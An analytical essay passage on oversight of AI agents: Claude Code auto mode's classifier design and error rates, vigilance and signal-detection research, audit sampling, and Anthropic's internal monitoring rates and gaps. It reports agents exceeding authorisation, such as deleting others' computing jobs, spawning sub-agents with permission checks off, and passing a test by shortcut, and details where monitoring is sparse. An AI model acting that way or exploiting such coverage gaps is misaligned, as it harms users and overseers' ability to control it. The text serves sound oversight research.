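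Retraining on reviewers' decisions doesn't solve this, because those decisions cover only what the current filter flagged. The next version can learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it gets no examples of the harm the current one misses. All the complaints are about false alarms, so engineers have a constant reason to raise the threshold and little evidence of how much more harm the filter would then miss.

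Some misses are discovered but, as with faulty code, these are mostly the obvious ones. To estimate the rest, someone has to check a sample of what the filter did not flag. This is possible only if the organisation has kept a record of that material, as RAND wanted the Air Force to keep its unwatched video.

### How auto mode decides in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code now has a filter, called "auto mode", that takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic released it as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, until then, cautious users approved most commands and file changes by hand and accepted 93% of the requests.

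On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that another program starts, with no user at the keyboard, still begin in manual mode.

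In the design Anthropic described in March, many actions skip the filter. Reading and searching files are allowed automatically because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because programmers can inspect them later through version control, which records every change. Like the choice RAND gave its supervisor, this first sort depends on the type of work rather than on what a particular edit contains.

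A second AI model, called a classifier, checks the remaining actions before they run. These include system commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and can then allow the action.

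The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive but mistaken one could lead the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In its tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Steve Tidwell, the aerospace manager who wanted companies to record agents' reasoning, would give a reviewer more information than the classifier gets. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation may help someone investigate a failure afterwards even if it is a poor basis for approval.

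Much of the classifier's work is deciding whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action is a good idea. The default rules cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security settings and bypassing checks on shared systems. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the task with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the task might have belonged to somebody else.

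When Claude Code blocks an action, it normally gives the reason to the agent rather than sending the block to a person. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and returns control to the user. In the March design, a session with no user available ended at that point.

Two later features make the filter stricter. The classifier should now refuse some actions even when the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code also refuses an action when the server that reviews actions returns no verdict.

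Auto mode differs from the running example, where a reviewer examines everything the filter flags. In auto mode, a false alarm usually makes the agent try again and doesn't affect the user, so the calculation no longer includes multiplying by the reviewer's 60%. But if the classifier passes a harmful action, no one can stop it before it runs. The user may find the damage later, if it shows in the finished work.

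### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work with Claude Code. The second contained 52 "overeager" actions, real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The third contained 1,000 attempts, generated by Anthropic, to send private data elsewhere.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
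|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch harmful actions that the first stage missed, and it may miss others. In the running example of 100,000 actions a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 8,500 actions and miss one or two of the 20 harmful ones. The two stages together would wrongly block about 400 and miss three or four. Most users would probably accept that trade for ordinary programming, but someone running a bank's payment system might not.

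Anthropic found that in most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for a more drastic step than the user had in mind. The drawbacks of trying to fix this through the classifier's instructions outweighed the benefits.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic tested only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. This excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's miss rate on those is higher if it tends to overlook the same things as people.

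Newer tests give different rates because they used different material. In August Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than people did in the same experiment. The company also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the cases fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come only from memorising Apollo's examples, though Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

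Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried to hijack recent Claude models by placing hostile instructions in material they would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with permission checks switched off. Almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also reports that since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, have included at least one block, and calls this evidence that the filter works. That may be right, but if the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto could therefore see the same 10% even if its agents never attempted anything harmful.

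## Human attention during long periods of review

The calculations for the running example assume that reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful actions a filter sends them. That number is invented, but since the Second World War psychologists have measured how well people notice rare events. Their results suggest that 60% is plausible for someone looking carefully, but far too high for a programmer who approves an agent's requests while doing other work.

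### How many screens one person can watch

RAND asked whether Air Force analysts could watch several drone videos at once, as security guards often do with camera screens. It found surprisingly few rigorous studies and relied mainly on experiments that A. H. Tickner, E. C. Poulton and colleagues published in 1972 and 1973. Britain's Home Office had begun using cameras to watch prison grounds after several escapes from maximum-security wings, and the experiments tested how many screens a guard could handle.

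Participants watched staged footage of a prison. Most of it showed normal activity, such as prisoners doing maintenance work, but now and then a prisoner would run somewhere or show unusual interest in an outside wall. The experimenters described only some of the suspicious incidents in advance, and asked participants to press a button whenever they thought they saw anything suspicious.

Everybody caught every incident when watching one screen. They caught 83–84% with four or nine screens, and 64% or fewer with sixteen. False alarms averaged about five per person per hour with one screen and rose by 50% to 300% with several. People were most likely to miss incidents that were brief or that appeared on the outer screens. Tickner and colleagues did not explain why nine screens were no harder than four.

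They also varied the length of the watch. When it lasted two hours instead of one, detection fell from 71% to 62% in the second hour. Cutting the watch to half an hour brought no measurable benefit.

The perfect score with one screen is probably an upper limit. A running prisoner is easy to notice, and the participants knew that something suspicious would happen within the hour. A real guard may go for months without seeing an escape attempt. A drone's camera also moves, and the analyst has to work out what normal activity looks like in an unfamiliar place.

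RAND concluded that the Air Force should keep one analyst on each screen whenever the video needed attention within seconds. This makes sense if every miss matters and there are enough analysts. With too few analysts, the same results support giving each one several screens. If incidents are equally common on every screen, one person who watches sixteen screens and detects 64% of incidents will catch about ten times as many as one person watching a single screen, but will miss more than a third.

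A programmer who has several agents running in different windows faces a similar choice. The prison figures may be too optimistic here, because movement on a screen attracts the eye in a way that a dangerous line of text doesn't. They are also hard to apply to other tasks. *Human Factors of CCTV*, a later survey, reports that the number of images a person can handle depends on the task's complexity, and that there is too little evidence to generalise from field experiments.

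### The vigilance decrement

Research on long watches began with radar. British aircrew searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens as a flight went on, even though they were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built the "Clock Test", in which a pointer moves in regular steps and occasionally makes a double step that the participant has to report.

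In one two-hour experiment, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Some people still detect the signals, but more slowly. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours and became slower to notice changes.

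*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth found a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. This is a problem for any organisation whose main safeguard is a reminder to read permission prompts carefully.

People also detect a smaller share of important events when harmless ones arrive faster, and their detection rate tends to fall more steeply over time. This happens even if important events become more frequent in proportion. So if an agent starts asking for approval twice as often, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of harmful requests even though the proportion that are harmful hasn't changed.

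These results don't establish a single safe shift length. Most of the decline in the laboratory comes within half an hour, yet Tickner and colleagues saw no benefit from shifts that short. The type of task may explain the difference. In some experiments where participants watched 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. A team that measures only the change during a shift could therefore conclude that its reviewers are alert when they have been missing many signals from the start.

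### Training and fatigue among drone-video analysts

Air Force analysts get far more training than the participants in these experiments. Hollock (2017), in *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, a paper for the Air Command and Staff College, says it lasts about 44 weeks. Most of it covers still images. Only about the last six weeks cover full-motion video, almost entirely on live missions with an instructor present.

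Practice can protect against the decrement, at least for some tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which participants practised for several hundred trials, until they could recognise the signal without effort. Their performance then stayed stable through the session, but it declined on tasks that still required deliberate thought. An experienced analyst may therefore still recognise trucks reliably at the end of a shift but be worse at judging whether a man beside the road is behaving oddly.

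The work alternates between monotony and crisis. Hollock writes that on a mission to learn the daily routine of a place, the aircraft may circle the same area for a whole shift without the analyst seeing anything significant. On another mission, the analyst may be helping troops under fire or warning a pilot about civilians near a target. An analyst may spend a decade or more at the round-the-clock analysis sites without the quiet period that other units get after a deployment.

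Hollock cites a 2012 RAND dissertation that found similar rates of burnout among these intelligence personnel, air traffic controllers and drone crews. Tedium could contribute to burnout as much as overwork does. These findings can't show how many events a tired analyst misses, because burnout isn't a measure of detection.

Paul, Fendley and Gibbs (2013), in *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics*, came closer to the analyst's actual task. They modelled the mental demands of four kinds of live mission, such as searching a route for bombs, to propose measures of performance. They report that analysts spend 80% of their time finding items of interest. If so, most of the job resembles the search tasks used in laboratory experiments, although those are much simpler.

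### More misses when targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no time limit. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the same drop in target frequency raised misses fourfold in a simulated baggage-screening task.

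This differs from Mackworth's problem because the target doesn't disappear. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments mostly use brief signals, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so research on rare targets probably applies to it better. The vigilance experiments are closer to watching an agent's commands scroll past.

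One cause is that people give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that, in studies of X-ray baggage images, people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare and decided sooner that nothing was there. This is a sensible way to save time if almost every bag is harmless, but the few dangerous bags get the same quick look.

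*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also show the effect, which it describes as stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts with many targets, during which participants were told whether they were right. This remedy also increased false alarms.

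In the running example, 0.02% of all actions are harmful. The filter raises this to about 0.9%, or one in 112, among the actions that reviewers see, which is close to Wolfe's rarest condition. Each of the 20 reviewers would check about 100 flagged actions a day, of which roughly one would be harmful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets, so the assumed detection rate of 60% is in the right range for visual search. Reading commands is a different task, so the detection rate could be higher or lower.

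By removing harmless actions, a good filter therefore saves time and also makes harmful actions a larger share of what reviewers see. The earlier multiplication left out this second effect, which alone may lead reviewers to catch more of the harmful actions.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. An analyst may accept a box labelled "truck" that is drawn around a shed, or may overlook a truck because the software didn't draw a box. Long stretches of reviewing and rare targets can both cause misses even when no machine is involved, whereas automation bias arises from having a machine's suggestion to rely on.

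*Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* (Hillstrom, Hope and Nee, 2008), a review for the Home Office, reports that people tend to misjudge how much to rely on an imperfect aid and how much to search for themselves. It cites an analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007), which suggested that people perform worse with an aid that is right less than 70% of the time than with no aid.

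By that standard, Project Maven's 60% accuracy with tanks is worrying. A single accuracy figure can also mislead the people who rely on it. The filter in the running example is right about 98% of all actions, yet 111 of every 112 flags are false alarms. A reviewer who has heard the 98% figure may trust the filter too much when it passes an action, and one who has spent a week checking flags may stop taking them seriously.

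People can rely on a machine without being careless. If one agent action in 5,000 is harmful, a programmer who approves every action without reading it will be right 4,999 times, and each of those approvals will make checking seem unnecessary. However, the one wrong approval may allow the agent to delete a customer database.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter cutoff

A reviewer who stops fewer harmful actions may have become worse at recognising them, or may need more evidence before stopping one. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations by counting false alarms as well as detections.

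Suppose the reviewer gives each action a score for how dangerous it seems. The scores of harmless actions form a bell curve, and those of harmful actions form a second, overlapping curve of the same width but with a higher average. The reviewer stops every action that scores above a cutoff, as a filter would.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It shows how well the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless, wherever the cutoff is:

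d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

Suppose a reviewer stops 60% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones at the start of a shift. Then d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds apart, is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90. Hours later the same reviewer stops 20% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones, so d′ is −0.84 + 2.58, or about 1.73. Detection has fallen by two-thirds although d′ has hardly changed, mainly because the reviewer has become less willing to say "stop".

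Other causes could produce the same fall in detection. The table applies three of them to the actions the filter flags in a day, of which 18 are harmful and about 2,000 are harmless.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 10.8 | 100 |
| Mostly a stricter cutoff | 20% | 0.5% | 1.73 | 3.6 | 10 |
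| Approves two-thirds without reading | 20% | 1.7% | 1.29 | 3.6 | 33 |
| Lower sensitivity, same cutoff | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 3.6 | 100 |

With a stricter cutoff, more than a quarter of the stopped actions are harmful, compared with about a tenth at the start of the shift. Users complain less, because reviewers stop only ten harmless actions a day instead of 100. A manager who judges reviewers by how often their stops are right would think they had improved, even though the number of harmful actions they approve had doubled from 7.2 to 14.4 a day.

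Researchers still disagree about which cause explains the vigilance decrement. John Swets, who helped develop the theory, concluded in 1977 that a stricter cutoff almost always accounts for part of it and often all of it. Judi See and colleagues (1995) analysed 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. *The vigilance decrement* explains why this finding may be an overestimate. In many experiments, participants raise very few false alarms to begin with. If that number can't fall much further, a stricter cutoff shows up only as fewer detections, which the formula counts as lost sensitivity.

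The review also considers people who stop paying attention for a while, as in the table's third case. The formula makes them look both less sensitive and stricter, even though they judge just as well when they do read. These lapses may be the most likely cause when people approve agent actions, since they can click "approve" without reading.

The remedy for missed actions depends on the cause. Feedback about misses may persuade a reviewer who stops actions only on strong evidence to stop more of them. A reviewer who has become less able to tell which actions to stop may need rest or a clearer display, and asking that person to stop more actions would mostly produce false alarms.

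### People and a classifier judging the same commands

The experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands also measured how well people catch them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells Claude Code and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

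The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

The classifier blocked most of the commands that people caught. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands it missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Asking people to check everything the classifier allowed would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people had instead made the final decision on everything it blocked, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. A person who knows that a classifier has flagged a command would probably look harder than these testers did. Still, the result supports Anthropic's choice to return most blocked actions to the agent instead of asking the user to approve them.

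Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts before the planted command appeared may have been clicking quickly from the beginning. Planting several commands in each session would let researchers compare each tester's early and late responses, but it would make dangerous commands less rare and might put the tester on guard.

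The figures also don't show whether testers became less able to recognise danger, because Anthropic published no false alarm rate for them. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts early on, about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. If that fell to 0.5% after 50 prompts, their sensitivity (d′) would stay at about 0.93, and the entire decline could be explained by testers needing stronger evidence before they refused. If it stayed at 3%, d′ would fall from 0.93 to 0.24. The missing rate also matters for the comparison with the classifier, because software that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

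The setting probably affected the result in both directions. Testers had little to lose in an environment that wasn't theirs, and might have refused the same command on their own computers. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. These details don't easily explain the large gap between 14% and 89%, though its size could be quite different among programmers working on their own code.

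Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

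If reviewers in the running example caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions that the filter sent them, they would stop about 2.4 of the 20 harmful actions each day instead of 10.8. They should do better than that because checking is their main job and they have two minutes for each action, whereas the testers were in the middle of programming.

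## Checking a sample of what the filter passed

In the running example, the filter passes 97,982 actions a day, and no reviewer sees the two harmful ones among them. Reviewers need only 67 of their 120 hours for the flagged actions, so they could spend the other 53 checking some of what the filter passed. This audit would come too late to stop the harm, but it could show how much the filter misses. Military analysts also go back over old material, mostly for other reasons.

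### Going back to recorded video

Analysts often search recorded video in response to an incident, as in RAND's hypothetical mortar attack. They know roughly when and where to look, so the search is quick. But it covers only one incident, so it can't show how often analysts miss things.

The slower study of old footage can include what RAND called "negative" exploitation, or learning from the absence of activity. For example, if video shows that nobody has driven down a usually busy road for two weeks, local people may know that it is mined. An archive of incident reports can't support this conclusion, because a lack of reports about the road could also mean that the analyst overlooked the cars or the camera was pointing somewhere else.

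Somebody likewise has to watch footage that produced no report to find what an analyst missed. RAND therefore wanted the Air Force to store its video in a searchable database, with the chat messages attached at the matching times, and thought keeping even a few months of it would be valuable. One special-operations squadron already had such a system, though an airman told RAND's researchers that the squadron had adopted the software only because it made PowerPoint slides easier to build.

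RAND took the idea from reality television, where a typical crew runs 12 to 16 cameras around the clock and records nearly everything. Staff write notes on events as they happen, and software attaches the notes to the video. Editors later search the notes and never rewatch most of the footage. This saves a great deal of time, but editors find only moments that somebody noticed. A military archive searched this way would have the same gap as an archive of reports, even if it held every frame.

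Note-takers on television crews usually watch four screens at once and accept that they will miss things, because the crew can correct an omission in the editing room. Light checking of AI agents likewise makes sense when someone can still undo the damage after finding it.

The Air Force had some quality control, such as the delayed replay in Kansas, which helped the crew correct false alarms but was a poor way to find events that nobody had called out. Public accounts of the exploitation centres don't seem to describe a routine in which a second analyst watches randomly chosen footage that the first found empty. Some units may do this internally, but it probably wasn't common, since Tingstad and colleagues found that many Air Force organisations couldn't regularly assess their surveillance at all.

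### The chance of finding a missed action

Suppose a share p of the passed actions is harmful, and reviewers pick n of them at random. Each pick is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one harmful action is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After reviewing the flagged actions, the reviewers in the example have time to check 1,582 of the passed ones. Two of the 97,982 passed actions are harmful, so p is about one in 49,000. Even if reviewers recognise every harmful action they open, they have only a 3.2% chance of finding at least one that day.

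On most days, then, the sample is clean. To see how much harm it could still have missed, look for the highest value of p at which a clean sample would turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,582 clean checks, the upper limit is about 0.19% of the actions that passed, so a manager who sees a clean sample can't rule out that the filter misses 186 harmful actions a day. If it missed that many while flagging 18, it would be catching only 9% of the harmful actions.

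Thirty days of checking without finding a missed action would narrow the range, lowering its upper limit to about six missed actions a day. But if the filter misses two a day, the reviewers have a 62% chance of finding at least one in thirty days, and need about 93 days to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the agents and the filter stay the same, which is a strong assumption when a company may switch its agents to a new model several times a year.

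Sampling is much better at exposing a bad filter. In an earlier variation on the example, the agents took 40 harmful actions a day and the filter missed 22 of them, but the reviewers' queue looked the same as it does with a good filter. A month of random checks would turn up about 11 of the missed actions on average, compared with one under the good filter, and a manager would notice that difference.

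Real reviewers also overlook some of the harmful actions they open. If they recognise 60% of them, the chance of finding one on any given day falls to 1.9%, and the limit after a day with no finds rises from 186 to 310. The true rate is probably below 60% here, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer, and harmful actions make up only one in 49,000 of the passed items, compared with one in 112 of the flagged ones.

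### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

Most randomly chosen actions will be routine, such as listing the files in a folder, so an organisation may prefer to check more of the actions that could do serious damage. It can use a stratified sample, which divides the actions into groups and draws randomly from each, taking a larger share of the groups that matter more. It can also use a risk-weighted sample, in which actions that appear more dangerous are more likely to be checked. The simplest risk-weighted sample takes the highest-scoring actions below the filter's threshold.

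Suppose 5,000 of the passed actions change shared systems, such as the customer database, and the rest do not. Each group contains one of the missed harmful actions. The table compares three ways to allocate the day's 1,582 checks.

| | Random | Stratified | Highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on shared systems | 81 | 1,000 | Depends on the scores |
| Checks on everything else | 1,501 | 582 | Depends on the scores |
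| Chance of finding the harmful action on shared systems | 1.6% | 20% | Certain if its score is high enough, otherwise zero |
| Upper limit for shared systems after a clean day | 186 | 15 | None |
| Upper limit for everything else after a clean day | 186 | 479 | None |

Stratifying gives the organisation a far better estimate for its shared systems and a worse one for the rest. The organisation can still estimate the total if it weights each group by its size and includes every group, but people tend to leave out groups they consider safe. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, lets agents read files without the classifier checking, so a company that audited only what the classifier had examined would learn nothing about harm done through reading.

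Checking the highest-scoring commands first may well find the most harm, but it can't measure the filter's misses, because the scores come from the filter. If the filter misreads a command and scores it 0.01, a sample chosen by score will never include that command. Reviewers would find the cases the filter nearly got right and wrongly conclude that it makes no worse mistakes.

A less extreme design gives every action some chance of being checked. The organisation can then estimate the total number of harmful actions by giving more weight to those that were less likely to be checked. A harmful action that had a one-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100. The estimate is unbiased but can be very unstable, since finding a single harmful action that had a one-in-1,000 chance adds 1,000 to the total.

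A simpler arrangement is to split the checks, for example by spending 1,200 on the highest scores and 382 on a random sample of the rest. If the random sample is clean, the limit is about 760 missed actions after a day and 25 after a month. This guarantee is much weaker than 1,582 random checks would give, but only the 382 random checks could turn up a kind of harm that the filter's designers hadn't thought of and the filter doesn't detect.

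### Common faults and rare disasters

Suppose that 1% of the passed actions have a minor fault, such as leaving temporary files behind. That is about 980 a day, and a random sample of 1,582 would contain about 16. After one day, the organisation could estimate the rate as between 0.5% and 1.5%, and after a month as between 0.9% and 1.1%. It could then change the agents' instructions and check whether the rate fell.

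The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on how many actions reviewers check, so it would be about the same if the agents took ten million actions a day. Opinion polls work the same way, which is why 1,500 people can represent a large country reasonably well.

Reviewers check 1.6% of actions, so a command that wipes the customer database has a 98.4% chance of escaping the sample. If it is sampled, the reviewer will see it only after the database is gone. Doubling the number of checks would raise the chance of catching the command to 3.2%, but reviewers would not discover it any earlier. To prevent this kind of harm, the organisation has to block the command before it runs or deny the agent access to the database.

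Sampling can still help prevent disasters indirectly when their causes occur often. If agents often use an administrator's password for jobs that don't need one, an audit will soon show it, and the organisation can take the password away before an agent misuses it.

### How Anthropic samples its agents' work

AI developers have begun to audit their own agents in this way, using other AI models for most of the reading. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covered automatic "offline" monitoring, or checks after the agent has acted, of its employees' use of Claude Code. Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, gives sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. A security blog summarises these rates in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

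| Internal traffic | What the monitoring model reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

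This is a stratified design, and the priorities look sensible. About half of the text from the common agent software eventually gets the fuller check, which includes the prompt. A second automatic stage then removes false alarms and leaves roughly 50 cases a week for people to read. These are the cases the software ranks highest, so reading them shows whether its alarms are justified but not how much it misses. A staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested for misses more directly by trying for three weeks to get past the monitoring, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

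A 0.2% sampling rate is less worrying for a long attack than for a single bad command. Each exchange has a one-in-500 chance of being selected. If an attack takes 1,000 exchanges and the software samples each one independently, it has an 86% chance of selecting at least one. The monitoring model would still have to recognise the attack from that exchange, which may show only an agent opening an ordinary web page.

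According to the blog, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. But the same post attributes the higher rating mainly to tests run by the UK AI Security Institute. This weakens the case against the sampling rates, because more sampling inside Anthropic might not have caught what happened in those tests. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covered most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

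### Activity missing from the records

The sampling formulas are valid only if every action has a chance of selection, and actions the organisation doesn't record have none. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Checking all the monitored traffic would not have revealed these actions, because they were not in it.

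In a much larger gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

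Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations, however, and one of its models, Sonnet 5, screened them and flagged 62 that did not come from authorised attack tests. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the 62. RAND wanted the Air Force to keep its video for situations like this, in which a log of flags or an archive of incident reports would have been empty. How reassuring the result is depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises misuse. People would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed to find out how many it missed.

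Good records also don't help if nobody acts on them. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation as early as late May. The observation was available for weeks, but nobody escalated it as significant.

### What auditors find in an agent's log

The calculations so far allow two minutes per action, but auditing a whole task takes far longer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

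Reading that log takes half an hour at 240 words a minute. The reviewers in the running example have 53 spare hours a day, enough to read about 105 such logs. If all 105 were clean, up to 2.9% of the agents' tasks could still have gone wrong. The log also may not contain what the auditor needs to know. Passi and Singh found that users often couldn't tell why an agent had chosen a tool or dropped a constraint, and that the relevant records were scattered among plans, tool calls and the agents' memory.

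A reviewer who reads only the final output works faster but can miss the fault. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code, on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

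With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong result. An auditor who compares outputs with known answers will therefore pass some runs that were right only by luck, and a larger sample will not correct that. The lead researcher described another fault that is even harder to see. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

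These few cases from one laboratory can't establish how often agents take such shortcuts, but they show that even fully attentive reviewers would miss some faults unless they knew how a biologist would have done the work.

Passi and Singh advise against saving time by relying on the agent's own explanation of what it did, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They would rather have developers build software that lets a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. That could make audits considerably faster. If it cut the reading time from 30 minutes to ten, the same reviewers could check about 316 tasks a day, which would lower the limit after a clean sample from 2.9% to just under 1%.

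## Human approval in AI-assisted military targeting

Armed forces rely heavily on having a person approve each air strike beforehand because a strike cannot be undone, whereas an analysis can be rerun if an audit shows that a coding agent used one fly instead of a whole group. The US military has kept this approval step while software has taken over more of the work leading up to it.

### From labelling trucks to nominating targets

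Project Maven began as a filter that labelled objects in drone video for analysts. The US military now uses a larger platform called Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which can support the whole process from labelling a truck to striking it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the platform works.

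The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. A detected object appears in a yellow box. If the user selects it as a target, the software suggests aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

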